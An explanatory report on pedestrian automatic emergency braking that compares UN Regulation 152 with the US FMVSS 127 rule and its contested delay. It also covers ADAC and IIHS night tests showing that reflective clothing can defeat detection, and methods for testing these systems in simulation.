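Regulation 152 took effect in January 2020. Its original version required a passenger car travelling at 30 km/h to stop before hitting a pedestrian dummy. At higher speeds, up to 60 km/h, the car could hit the dummy if it had slowed enough. Later amendments revised these requirements and added others for crossing cyclists.

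These figures apply to one unobstructed pedestrian crossing near the middle of the car's path, on a flat, dry road in daylight. The regulation allows a car to perform worse in other conditions, as long as the system does not switch itself off or change its strategy unreasonably. Approval therefore provides almost no measured evidence of how a car brakes at night or for a child who steps out from between parked cars.

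The EU's General Safety Regulation made pedestrian and cyclist detection compulsory for new types of car in July 2024 and for all new cars in July 2026. Braking for other vehicles had become compulsory two years earlier in each case. Buyers in Europe can now assume that a new car has some form of automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, though it may only meet this modest standard.

In 2025 China's industry ministry consulted on a mandatory version of GB/T 39901, the voluntary national standard for automatic braking in light vehicles. The draft added tests with pedestrians and two-wheelers and extended the standard from passenger cars to light goods vehicles. The ministry planned to bring it into force in January 2028.

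### Why a ban on contact affects false braking

The stopping example helps explain why manufacturers object so strongly to the American rule. At 30 km/h, with an impact at the centre of the car, the car can delay braking until a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h is 16 cm from its path. A system that met the original European requirement could therefore delay braking until a collision was nearly certain.

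At 60 km/h, if the impact would be at 25% of the car's width, the car has to brake while the pedestrian is still 1.25 m outside its path. An average pedestrian could still stop about 60 cm short of that path, so the system has to brake for someone who may be about to stop at the kerb.

However, the car will not always be travelling at 60 km/h, and a manufacturer can use cues such as where a pedestrian is looking or whether they have begun to slow down. The calculation shows that a strict test leaves less time to decide whether to brake, but it does not estimate how many extra false stops would result.

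The American rule has two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. Both take place at 80 km/h, and the system may not add more than 0.25 g of deceleration, about 2.5 m/s². Neither test includes a pedestrian, so a system that brakes for everyone standing at a kerb could pass both. According to the contents list of NHTSA's rule, the agency also considered two alternatives, documentation of the manufacturer's development process and a requirement to store data. Stored data would have been more informative than documentation because they could show how often cars brake unnecessarily after they are sold.

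Regulation 152 relies more on a general duty. Manufacturers must design the system to avoid braking where the driver would not see a collision coming, and must demonstrate this to the authority. This duty covers more situations than two fixed tests do, but it sets no maximum rate of false braking, so its effect depends heavily on how closely the authority examines the evidence.

Regulation 152 permits a manual off switch if using it takes at least two deliberate actions, whereas NHTSA prohibits any control whose only purpose is to deactivate AEB and refused manufacturers' requests to allow one. Drivers in the US who find the braking annoying can therefore do less about it, which makes the lack of a pedestrian test for false braking more serious.

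### A European rule that continues after approval

UN Regulation 171 takes a broader approach to testing but covers a different function, driver control assistance systems. These steer and control speed continuously while the driver remains responsible. The regulation has been in force since September 2024. The approving authority examines the manufacturer's safety documentation and has the system tested on a track and on public roads. After sale, the manufacturer must monitor the system and report safety-relevant events to the authority.

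A pedestrian AEB system needs the same combination of evidence, but Regulation 152 does not require it. Approval under Regulation 171 does not show that the AEB system works well.

### The American dispute, from 2021 to 2024

In November 2021 the US Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require automatic emergency braking on all new passenger vehicles. By then, 20 manufacturers had promised to fit it voluntarily. According to IIHS, a system only had to slow the car by at least 10 mph (16 km/h) in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both, to meet that pledge. The tests used another vehicle as the target, so a car could qualify without detecting pedestrians.

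NHTSA proposed its standard in June 2023 and received more than 1,000 comments. The proposal gave manufacturers three years to meet most of the requirements and four to meet all of them, including the pedestrian tests at full speeds. The final rule gave large manufacturers until September 2029 and small ones an extra year, so the industry already had more time before it went to court.

NHTSA argued that ratings and voluntary commitments would not be enough. When electronic stability control and rear visibility were only part of its consumer rating programme, about 70% of vehicles had them. NHTSA doubted that pedestrian automatic emergency braking would become even that common without a mandate, because it mainly protects someone other than the buyer. It expected the whole rule, including braking for other vehicles, to save at least 362 lives a year.

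The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main trade group, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider, as did Toyota, Volkswagen and the small sports-car maker Glickenhaus. The Alliance wanted the rule to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. A car braking fully from that speed stops in 43 cm, so a car that started at 60 km/h could have begun braking 0.026 s later and still passed. That is less than one frame from a camera running at 30 frames per second. Cars would still have had to brake almost as early, but they would no longer have failed by a few centimetres.

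Their broader objection was that NHTSA had not shown the standard to be practicable. According to NHTSA's summary of the petition, the Alliance made these points about the agency's tests:

- No vehicle in the 2020 research met all the requirements for both pedestrians and vehicles ahead.
- In the 2023 research, only one vehicle avoided a car ahead at every speed and in every scenario, and even that one did not manage it on every run in the hardest condition.
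- In tests of three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, the time to collision at which braking began varied by at least 0.15 s.

The last of these can have a large effect. If a car that would only just stop in time from 40 km/h starts braking 0.15 s later, it hits the dummy at about 20 km/h. Manufacturers therefore have to make their cars brake early enough on average to allow for this variation, which again increases the risk of false braking. NHTSA replied that each manufacturer is responsible for the variation between its own cars, that the rule does not prescribe when to brake, and that the Alliance had not shown that the problem was unique to AEB.

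NHTSA argued that the standard was practicable, pointing out that the successful vehicle cost less than the market average and had not been designed for the new standard. It also cited an IIHS test in which vehicles approach a stationary car at 70 km/h. The share that avoided contact in every run rose from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024. NHTSA further argued that US law lets it set standards that force manufacturers to develop technology, so it can adopt a standard even if no current vehicle meets every requirement.

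The IIHS figures show fast progress, but with a car as the target. They are weaker evidence that systems would soon stop for a pedestrian in the dark, who is much harder to recognize. The Alliance's evidence was also limited, since it gave NHTSA no new data apart from a simulation of the obstructed crossing.

On 26 November 2024 NHTSA published its amendments, which clarified where the visual warning must appear and how the car must mute other sounds during an audible warning. They also corrected the test with the obstructed child, which was harder than intended for very narrow cars at the edge of the permitted tolerances. NHTSA kept the single test run and the ban on contact. It rejected Glickenhaus's request to exempt cars with manual gearboxes because such cars with AEB were already widely available.

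### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The Alliance challenged the rule in a federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. The Department of Transportation then postponed the effective date of the November amendments. Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that the lawsuit, further regulatory action and a freeze by the Trump administration had left manufacturers unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would take effect.

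On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The proposal would also clarify the permitted errors in test speed and add a way to check that a car detects faults in its own system. The public has 60 days from publication in the Federal Register to comment. The 2029 deadline remains in force until NHTSA adopts a final version.

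NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". As evidence, NHTSA's announcement cites preliminary tests of 2025 models from its consumer rating programme, in which cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement does not give the number of cars, the speeds or the failure rates, or separate pedestrian tests from tests with a vehicle ahead, for which FMVSS 127 sets speeds of up to 100 km/h. "High speed" could therefore refer mostly to the vehicle tests. NHTSA's pedestrian results of September 2026 measure how badly a car injures someone it hits, not whether it brakes, so they do not provide the missing information.

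Even a high failure rate among 2025 models would not prove that manufacturers need until 2031, because they designed many of those cars before the final rule existed and none of the cars had to meet it. The Alliance made a similar argument in 2024, objecting that NHTSA's test cars had been built for the much weaker voluntary pledge and so could not show that the new standard was practicable. Showing whether progress has stalled would require results for successive model years rather than a single year, broken down by scenario and lighting conditions.

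Chase (2026), in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, called the delay unnecessary. She heads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and police groups and insurers. She argued that manufacturers already had more than five years to comply, that 90% of new cars had some form of AEB, and that the same department was speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. She also opposed weakening the requirements themselves.

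The 90% figure is her weakest point, because it includes any system that takes 10 mph off the car's speed in one easy test. Her point about time is stronger. NHTSA knew when it set the 2029 deadline that most cars could not yet comply, and it allowed a long lead time so that manufacturers could bring them up to the standard.

How much harm the delay would do depends on what manufacturers do in the meantime. Americans buy roughly 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, so about 32 million vehicles could be sold during the two-year delay without having to meet the standard. Most will have some pedestrian AEB anyway, so the delay would sacrifice only the extra protection that compliant systems provide. But a system rushed into production could brake wrongly in millions of cars at once. NHTSA is now asking for data on practicability, false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. Without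 such data, no one can show whether the extra two years would prevent more harm than they cause.

### A minimum and a rating

Suppose a car travelling at 60 km/h in daylight approaches an adult dummy crossing the road and hits it at 9 km/h, with the impact point at the centre. The car fails FMVSS 127, but a run like this would pass under Regulation 152. In Euro NCAP's test of an adult crossing from the near side, it earns three-quarters of the score for that grid cell. The car does the same thing in each case and removes most of the danger to the pedestrian, so "passed" or "failed" means little without the rule it refers to.

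A legal minimum applies to every model, including ones that no rating body has tested and whose buyers never look at ratings. If manufacturers comply, it limits how badly the worst new car can perform in the specified conditions. It does not distinguish a car that barely passes from one that passes by a wide margin, and once a car has passed, the law gives its manufacturer no reason to improve it.

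Ratings can reward that improvement and can change faster. IIHS introduced its pedestrian evaluation in 2019, later added tests at night, and credits the evaluation with helping to make pedestrian detection common. But a manufacturer can accept a poor score or concentrate on the easiest points to earn. NHTSA's programme grades driver assistance less finely. NHTSA (2025) awards a checkmark for each driver assistance system that meets its criteria, and stars only for crash protection and rollover. The agency decided to add pedestrian AEB from the 2026 model year, but later postponed this to 2027.

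Neither kind of test addresses all pedestrian deaths. NHTSA found that 65% of pedestrian deaths in the US involved the front of a light vehicle. Forward-facing AEB on cars and light trucks could not have prevented the other third or so, however strict the standard. Within that 65%, the benefit depends on how closely the people and streets in the tests resemble those in the crashes.

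## Testing in darkness and with pedestrians who differ from the standard dummy

Legal tests and ratings mostly use the same few dummies in the same clothes. Testers can change the clothing, light or weather and keep the rest of the test the same to find out whether a car that stops for the dummy would also stop for other people. Some of the worst results have come from tests with clothing meant to make people easier to see.

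### ADAC's test of reflective clothing

The six cars in ADAC's October 2026 test were the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. Hesse (2026), in *ADAC-Studie*, reports that ADAC based the runs on Euro NCAP's night tests and changed what the dummies wore:

| Dummy | Result |
|---|---|
| Adult in an ordinary warning vest | All six cars avoided a collision |
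| Adult in standardised reflective workwear | Nearly all braked too late or not at all |
| Child in dark clothing | All six cars detected the child |
| Child in reflective clothing with a school bag | Nearly all failed |

The Mercedes was the only car to detect a child in reflective clothing who ran out from behind a parked car. It also handled all the other variations, according to Auto24's *ADAC виявила, що сучасні авто "зависають" від світловідбивного одягу* (2026).

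ADAC determined a separate reference speed for each car, presumably one at which the car could handle the ordinary dummy. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of clothing, because it compares each car with itself. But the results don't show which cars are better, since a car that failed at a high speed may be better than one that passed at a low speed. The method could also make a small effect look large. If the reference speed was close to the fastest at which a car could stop, a slight delay in detection would cause a collision. In the stopping example, a delay of 0.1 s meant an impact at 18 km/h. A count of collisions does not distinguish a car that braked slightly late from one that did not brake at all, which is a much more serious problem.

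The comparison for the child is also weak because the clothing and the school bag changed together, and a bag alters a child's outline. Most of the cars failed with the combination, but the test does not show how much the reflective material contributed.

### Strips, jackets and street lighting

IIHS had found a similar problem in the US almost two years earlier. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested a Mazda CX-5, a Honda CR-V and a Subaru Forester, all from 2023. Each car approached a crossing at 40 km/h while an adult dummy walked out from the near or far side, on course for an impact at 25% of the car's width. The dummy wore one of four outfits: black clothing, white clothing, black clothing under a reflective running jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips 3 cm wide at the joints and on the limbs. Light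 towers set the average illumination at the crossing to 0, 10 or 20 lux. The researchers tested every combination with low beams and added high-beam runs for the dummy in black.

The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The Honda hit it in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2% (one collision). Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy with reflective strips, whatever the street lighting. The Honda also did not slow for the dummy in the reflective jacket.

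The Mazda's results show why it is hard to say in general whether an outfit helps or harms. The table gives the car's average speed reduction with low beams.

| Clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| White | about 34% | about 34% | about 34% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

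Without street lighting, the jacket improved the Mazda's braking, but at 20 lux the car did better when the dummy wore plain black. A tester who used only one light level could therefore have concluded either that the jacket helps or that it makes things worse. A tester who stopped at 10 lux would have concluded that street lighting makes no difference to a pedestrian in black.

These averages come from few runs. Kidd and Spivey made up to three runs in each condition, ending a condition early if the car clearly failed or almost stopped twice in a row. The Subaru's total of 53 runs fits two runs in 25 conditions and three in the one with the collision. Each figure in the table probably combines four to six runs, so the difference between 30% and 34% is not meaningful. The result for the strips is much more reliable. Across both walking directions and all three light levels, the Honda and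 the Mazda probably each had about a dozen runs with strips. If a car had a 50% chance of braking in each run, the chance of no braking in 12 runs would be 1 in 4,096.

Kidd and Spivey put their strips on black clothing and wondered whether road workers' clothing, which has strips on bright fluorescent material, would preserve the human outline better. ADAC's results suggest that in many cars it does not. A study by AAA used workwear with a fluorescent shirt and trousers, which AAA describes as common among road workers and first responders. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that four cars approached a crossing adult dummy at 25 mph (40 km/h), by day and by night, and that performance with this clothing was mixed.

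### Why bright clothing can hide a person

Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source. A car's headlights are close enough to both the driver's eyes and the camera behind the windscreen that the material looks very bright to both. Strips are placed on the joints because people are good at recognising a walker from a few moving points at the wrists, knees and ankles, which researchers call the perception of biological motion.

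A detector that has learned to recognise whole bodies may not be able to use these points. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips broke the dummy into separate segments, so the software no longer detected a complete human form. Volvo's early camera, for example, could recognise a pedestrian only when the head, shoulders and legs were visible. A radar reflection would not help if the software also needed the camera to identify a pedestrian.

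The position of the reflectors also seems to matter. Auto24 reports that ADAC found low reflectors especially problematic, which would explain why full workwear caused difficulty and a vest did not. The shape of the headlight beam may be the reason. Low beams send most of their light below roughly headlight height to avoid dazzling other drivers, so bands on the lower legs receive far more light than a vest does. The camera image may then show two bright stripes near the road and little above them. The published results do not include a test of this explanation.

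ADAC blames how the software classifies road users more than the sensors, and believes an update could fix many of the cars already sold. Kidd and Spivey left open whether the hardware was inadequate or the algorithms were too brittle. ADAC's view fits the fact that the same sensors detected a child in dark clothing, who reflects much less light. But very bright strips could also overload part of the camera image, which would be partly a hardware problem. Testers could find the cause in a particular car by repeating the same runs after a software update. If the car then stopped, its sensors were already good enough.

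The Subaru's results show that a car on sale in 2023 could handle all these outfits. Its system compares images from two side-by-side cameras to measure an object's distance, which it can do before identifying the object. That may have helped, but results from one car are not enough to determine which part of its design was responsible.

Pedestrians still have good reason to wear reflective clothing. ADAC advises them to keep wearing it, and Kidd made the same recommendation in Streetsblog USA (2025). Automatic braking matters only when the driver fails to brake, and reflective clothing makes that less likely. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 drivers would fail to notice a pedestrian in dark clothing and that automatic braking would prevent 7 of the 10 collisions, leaving 3. Even if reflective clothing disabled the braking completely, the pedestrian would be safer wearing it as long as fewer than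 3 drivers in 1,000 failed to notice the pedestrian. Reflective clothing may also reduce automatic braking less on an unlit road. Without street lighting, the Honda did not slow for the dummy in black on low beams, so adding reflective strips could not reduce its braking further.

### Darkness, rain, fog and glare

High beams improve detection considerably. When the dummy wore black and there was no street lighting, switching from low to high beams raised the average speed reduction from 0% to 40% in the Honda and from 30% to 68% in the Mazda. Kidd and Spivey also cite an earlier IIHS study in which systems braked later and less at night with low beams than by day, while high beams brought performance close to the daytime level.

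The main problem at this speed is probably that low beams light the pedestrian's legs but leave the head and shoulders dark. Their range is unlikely to be the main problem, because a car at 40 km/h needs only 10.2 m to stop, based on the braking figures from the stopping example. Street lighting can light the upper body, but it has to come from the right direction, because a lamp behind the pedestrian could provide plenty of light and still leave a dark silhouette. Kidd and Spivey cite US federal guidance that recommends 20 lux at crossings, measured 1.5 m above the road, with lamps at least 3 m before the crossing so that the pedestrian looks brighter than the background.

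A night test therefore needs to specify the headlight setting, the level of street lighting and the position of the lamps. A car that behaved like the Mazda would do much better in a night test with bright street lighting than in the American tests, which rely on the headlights.

Fog reduces contrast with distance. By day, a standard approximation for the share of contrast that remains is

e^(−3d/V),

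where d is the distance to the pedestrian and V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which only 5% remains. If visibility is 50 m, a pedestrian 30 m away keeps 17% of the original contrast, and one 14.9 m away keeps 41%. In the 50 km/h example, the car must brake at 14.9 m, so the camera may have a usable image at that moment but too little time beforehand to track the pedestrian. At night, fog also scatters the headlights back into the camera.

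ADAC tested cars in an indoor weather hall run by the engineering company AVL, where it could repeat the same heavy rain and dense fog for each car. 4activeSystems' *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog* reports that many of the cars did not detect pedestrians reliably in fog, while the Mercedes CLA did well. 4activeSystems supplied the dummies and has an interest in promoting such tests, but the finding is plausible. The drops in artificial rain and fog can differ in size from natural ones, which affects how they scatter light.

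Rain on an outdoor track reduces grip as well as visibility. Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes just in time to stop for a pedestrian on a dry road. If the road is wet and deceleration falls from 9 to 7 m/s², the car hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h, even though it detected the pedestrian just as early. To tell poor detection from poor grip, testers need to record when braking began as well as the impact speed.

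In 2021, AAA sprayed water onto the windscreens of test cars. The cars then hit a stationary car in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. Simulated insects and dirt on the windscreen had little effect. A car is larger than a person and reflects radar more strongly, so these results are weak evidence of how the systems would respond to a pedestrian. The tests also did not measure the effect of water on the radar, which stayed dry.

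Glare adds a veil of light across the image. If the veil is as bright as the background behind the pedestrian, it halves the contrast between them. A tester can reproduce this at night with fixed headlights facing the car. Glare from low sun is harder to reproduce because the sun moves during a series of runs and its effect depends on the windscreen's angle and cleanliness.

### How a dummy qualifies as a pedestrian

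Standards for the test dummy, such as ISO 19206-2 and the American SAE J3116, describe measurable properties. For cameras, these include body size and proportions, posture, clothing colour and leg movement. The clothes must also reflect a suitable amount of near-infrared light, because some sensors use it.

For radar, the main property is the radar cross-section, which expresses how strongly an object reflects a radar signal. A laboratory measures it from several angles or distances and compares it with limits based on real people. The strength of the signal that returns to the radar follows

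P ∝ σ/R⁴,

where σ is the radar cross-section and R is the distance. If a dummy reflects twice as strongly as a slightly built person, the radar receives the same signal from the dummy at a distance 19% greater, because the fourth root of 2 is 1.19. Moving legs matter too, since each leg moves at a different speed from the body and adds its own small frequency shifts to the signal.

A dummy that meets these limits resembles a typical person in the measured properties, but some manufacturers' software may still classify the two differently. A detector may respond to a detail outside the standard, such as the texture of the face or the platform under the feet. The limits also describe the dummy in its normal clothes, so the validation no longer fully covers its appearance on camera once testers dress it in reflective workwear.

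Kidd and Spivey are also concerned that requiring a uniform dummy may encourage manufacturers to design detection too narrowly around it, so they want test organisations to vary its clothing. Such tests are still open to Perez and colleagues' objection that a car may miss an altered dummy but detect a real person dressed the same way. ADAC's control runs partly address this objection, because the cars detected the same kind of dummy in other clothes. A more direct check would be to park the car, have volunteers and the dummy walk past at a safe distance in the same outfits, and compare how far away the software recognises each.

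### Children, seated people and skin tone

Neither Euro NCAP's track tests nor the American tests include someone in a wheelchair. A seated person has a different outline and no walking movement, which could make them harder for a camera to classify. A wheelchair's metal parts may give radar a stronger signal, so testing the camera alone could misrepresent how well the complete car detects wheelchair users.

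Auto-Medienportal's *Der ADAC sieht Nachholbedarf bei rückwärtigen Notbremsassistenen* reports one production-car result on posture. When ADAC tested ten cars with automatic braking in reverse, a Mercedes E 220 missed a child dummy sitting on a toy car. Reversing systems use different sensors, so the result does not carry over to forward braking. The overall grade can also obscure such a failure. *Notbremssysteme für Rückwärtsfahrt*, the results sheet from the Austrian club ÖAMTC, groups the child on the toy car with the stationary obstacles, which make up 20% of the grade, while standing and walking pedestrians make up 50%. If the two obstacle tests count equally, a car could miss the seated child every time, pass everything else and score 90%, which is still "good".

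Most evidence on age and skin tone comes from tests of research detectors that process photographs. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, labelled pedestrians in a large set of driving images by skin tone and found that detectors were less accurate for people with darker skin. Neither the time of day nor partly hidden bodies explained the difference. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight detectors and found that they missed children considerably more often than adults.

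Children's smaller size probably explains part of the difference. A child 1.2 m tall at 20 m takes up the same height in the image as an adult 1.8 m tall at 30 m. Engineers can compare detection of children and adults at equal distances to learn how much risk a child faces, and at equal image sizes to help find out whether the detector has also learned too little about children's proportions.

Neither study measured whether a production car would brake. A car's software sees a pedestrian in many successive frames, may also use radar, and was probably trained on different images. To see how a gap in detection might affect braking, take a system that needs five consecutive detections and a camera with 30 frames per second. If the detector finds one person in 90% of frames and another in 70%, and each frame is independent, the expected wait is

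(1 − p⁵) / ((1 − p)·p⁵) frames,

where p is the detection rate. That gives about 7 frames (0.23 s) for the first person and 16.5 frames (0.55 s) for the second. When both have been in view for three seconds, the difference hardly matters. In Euro NCAP's test with a child behind parked cars, the software has only a little over 0.3 s at 50 km/h, so the second person would usually be detected too late.

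However, frames are not independent. If a detector misses someone because of their clothing or posture, it may miss them in every frame, and more time would not help. Tests on photographs can therefore exaggerate or understate a difference in braking, and only runs with a complete car can measure it.

Detectors can also miss people in groups. They commonly treat overlapping detections as the same person and keep only one, so they may discard the detection of a child walking close to an adult. The car will still brake for the adult, which protects the child while the two stay together, but this becomes dangerous if the child runs ahead. A useful group test would therefore have one dummy move away from the other, rather than just add more dummies to the usual crossing.

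### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test changes one factor at a time and keeps the car's speed, the dummy's path, the light and the software version the same. To separate the effects of clothing and a school bag, ADAC could use four versions of the child dummy: dark clothing without a bag, dark clothing with a bag, reflective clothing without a bag, and reflective clothing with a bag. If only the last version led to failures, the cause would be the combination of reflective clothing and a bag.

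The unchanged dummy serves as the control, and testers should alternate it with the changed one. If they ran all the controls first, the sky might darken or dew might form on the windscreen before the other runs, and they could mistake the effect of either for an effect of clothing.

A few repeated runs can make a difference in results much more convincing. Suppose a car stops in every control run and hits the dummy in every run with the new clothing. The table gives the chance of a split this complete if clothing made no difference and the same number of collisions were spread randomly among the runs.

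| Runs per condition | Chance of a complete split in this direction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 6 |
| 3 | 1 in 20 |
| 5 | 1 in 252 |

Two runs per condition are therefore weak evidence on their own, though consistent results across several conditions can make up for the small number of runs, as they did with the reflective strips. Five runs are enough to establish a large effect in one car, but small effects need many more.

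Testers should publish the impact speed of every run as well as the number of hits. An average speed reduction of 84% from 40 km/h over four runs could mean that the car hit the dummy at about 6 km/h every time, or that it stopped three times and hit the dummy once at 26 km/h, which is much more dangerous for a pedestrian.

The time to collision when braking begins reveals problems that don't show up in the number of hits or the impact speeds. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 1.4 s for the standard dummy and at 1.2 s for the modified one stops in time in both tests, but the 0.2 s delay could lead to a collision at a higher speed or on a wet road.

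### When a few cars support a general claim

One car that repeatedly fails to brake for a dummy wearing reflective strips disproves the claim that pedestrian AEB works whatever people wear, and gives its manufacturer enough reason to start looking for a fix. A claim about most new cars needs a representative sample. Five of the six models ADAC tested failed the test with the child behind the parked car. If ADAC had drawn those models at random, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate among all models would run from 36% to nearly 100%. ADAC did not draw them at random, and different makes may buy cameras and software from the same supplier, in which case six models provide less information than six independent designs.

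Agreement between different laboratories is more useful than extra runs on the same car. IIHS tested three small SUVs on the American market, and ADAC tested six newer cars in Germany with different clothing. Both found cars that stopped for a dummy in ordinary clothes under some night-time conditions but failed to stop when it wore certain reflective materials. These results support the claim that reflective clothing can seriously impair pedestrian detection in a range of cars. Every car in ADAC's test stopped for the warning vest, however, so the claim does not extend to all reflective clothing.

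Estimating how many people this affects would require knowing how often pedestrians wear such clothing at night, how many cars have the fault and how often drivers fail to brake on their own. Streetsblog USA (2025) quotes AAA's advice not to rely on automation alone to avoid pedestrians. The track results are enough to justify that advice, even without an estimate of the number of injuries.

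## Testing in simulation and checking the simulator

Running all 15,625 crossings from the scenario grid on a track with a dummy would be impractical. If each crossing takes five seconds, a simulator running in real time would finish them in under 22 hours, and it could include wet roads and people of any size. But the results depend on models of the sensors, the brakes and the pedestrian, and some of these are much easier to check than others.

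### What is real in each kind of test

Engineers call these set-ups "in-the-loop" tests because the braking system and its simulated surroundings respond to each other. *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation* (Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues, 2023) defines the first three types in the table. The fourth tests a complete car with simulated objects.

| Type | What is real | What it is good for |
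|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing: a simplified model stands in for the braking software | Trying out a design early |
| Software-in-the-loop | The production code | Finding programming errors and badly chosen thresholds |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The production code on its own control unit | Finding delays and faults in the electronics |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A complete car, on an empty track or a test bench | Measuring real braking for a pedestrian who is not there |

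Software-in-the-loop tests are the easiest to run in large numbers because they need only computers. The names of in-the-loop tests are used loosely. For example, *A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies*, from the vehicle-testing standards body ASAM, uses the heading "vehicle-in-the-loop" for an example in which the car, driver and road are all virtual.

Even a simulation that runs the production code may not test the hardest part, which is recognising people in images. Many simulators give the software a finished list of objects, such as "pedestrian, 14 m ahead, walking at 5 km/h", so the recognition code never runs. To test that code, engineers have to supply artificial images or real recordings.

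### Replaying a recording and closing the loop

The simplest virtual test replays recorded sensor data to new software and checks when the software would have braked. Because the images are real, replay is well suited to testing, for example, whether an update recognises people in reflective workwear. It cannot show whether the car would have stopped, because the recording does not change when the software brakes. After half a second of braking at 9 m/s², the car would be 1.1 m behind its recorded position and 16 km/h slower, but the images would still come from the original drive.

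In a closed-loop simulation, the car's braking changes its position, which changes what its sensors detect next. Often only the car can respond. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), for example, the other vehicle follows a predetermined path whatever the automated car does.

### A counterfactual simulation, step by step

Counterfactual simulation replays a reconstructed crash with the braking system added, to see whether the system would have helped. The example below uses the sensor and trigger of a generic system from *Holistic pedestrian safety assessment for average males and females* (Leo, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2023), and the brakes from the stopping example.

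1. **Reconstructed crash.** A car at 50 km/h hit a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h with the middle of its front. The driver did not brake.
2. **Sensor model.** The sensor covers a cone 60° wide and 60 m long. It detects a pedestrian who has been fully in view for 0.15 s, which happens early here because nothing blocks the view.
3. **Trigger rule.** The system brakes when the time to collision falls to 1 s, with the car 13.9 m away.
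4. **Braking model.** After a delay of 0.3 s, the car slows at 9 m/s².
5. **New impact.** The car reaches the pedestrian at 15 km/h instead of 50. It arrives 0.37 s later than in the real crash, so the pedestrian has walked another 0.5 m and is now near the far corner of the car.
6. **Injury risk.** The formula that López Rosado and colleagues quote gave a 70-year-old an 18% risk of death at 50 km/h and 3% at 30 km/h. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through those two values gives about 0.7% at 15 km/h.

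Braking can prevent a collision even when the car does not stop in time, because a pedestrian running at 10 km/h would have left the car's path by the time the car arrived.

To estimate the benefit across many crashes, the analyst gives each crash i a weight wᵢ for how many real crashes it represents. If R is the risk of death at a given impact speed, vᵢ the original impact speed and uᵢ the new one, the share of deaths prevented is

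1 − Σ wᵢ·R(uᵢ) / Σ wᵢ·R(vᵢ),

with R(uᵢ) set to zero if there is no collision.

Small errors in the reconstruction can change the result considerably. If the car was travelling at 45 km/h, it would have stopped in time. At 55 km/h, it would have hit the pedestrian at 23 km/h. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 7 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h would hit the pedestrian at 27 km/h. Analysts should simulate each crash many times with values drawn from the plausible range and report the spread of results.

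### 925 German junction crashes

Zimmermann and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Bosch used this method to test a braking system that also receives radio messages from other vehicles. The messages give each vehicle's position, speed and heading, so the system can detect a vehicle hidden behind a building. Current messages do not meet the safety requirements for triggering a full emergency stop, so the researchers let them trigger only partial braking at 4 m/s², while the car's own sensors could trigger braking at 9 m/s².

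They started with injury crashes in which the front of a car hit the side of another car or a bicycle, about 45,000 a year in Germany. Further filters reduced these to the 9,600 that the 925 simulated cases represent. The other vehicle followed its reconstructed path, and every 0.01 s the simulator checked whether the car should brake. For a full stop, all of these conditions had to hold:

- The sensors had detected the other vehicle, which took 0.2 s once it was in view.
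- The software predicted a frontal collision no more than 1.25 s away.
- The car had reached the last point at which full braking could still prevent the collision.
- The driver could no longer steer clear and was not accelerating by more than 1 m/s².

The partial brake had similar conditions, but it could act while steering clear was still possible. The researchers also tried letting it act earlier. They assumed that every vehicle was transmitting and that every message within 56 m arrived, with a delay of 0.3 s. The table shows the share of the 925 crashes avoided by a car with one camera and one radar.

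| Earliest partial braking before the predicted crash | Own sensors only | Radio-triggered partial braking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 36.4% | 74.4% | 88.3% |
| 1.5 s | 36.4% | 57.1% | 81.9% |
| 1.25 s | 36.4% | 41.0% | 75.5% |

Most of this improvement may come from braking earlier and more gently rather than from the radio. When the car relied on its own sensors, late detection was the main cause of failure in only 12.6% of cases, while a slippery road was the main cause in 27.7%. The software planned each stop as if the tyres could deliver 9 m/s², but the average friction coefficient was 0.81, which allows about 7.9 m/s². With the researchers' half-metre safety margin, a car that plans its stop this way from 50 km/h is still moving at about 14 km/h when it reaches the crash point. Partial braking at 4 m/s² rarely runs into this problem. But it has to start earlier, when the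 other vehicle may still be hidden, so the radio probably contributes more than one would infer from the 12.6% figure.

Changing how the system used the car's existing sensors had a larger effect than adding sensors. With four more radars, the system avoided 38.9% of the crashes instead of 36.4%. With the existing sensors, it avoided 62.3% when the software had data on the road's friction and could act before steering became impossible. The researchers made the two software changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

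All 925 cases ended in a collision, so the simulation could not show any false braking. With such data, earlier braking will usually look better, although it might also make the car brake for vehicles that were about to stop. The study also counted only avoided crashes, so a car that hit a cyclist at 14 km/h counted the same as one that never braked.

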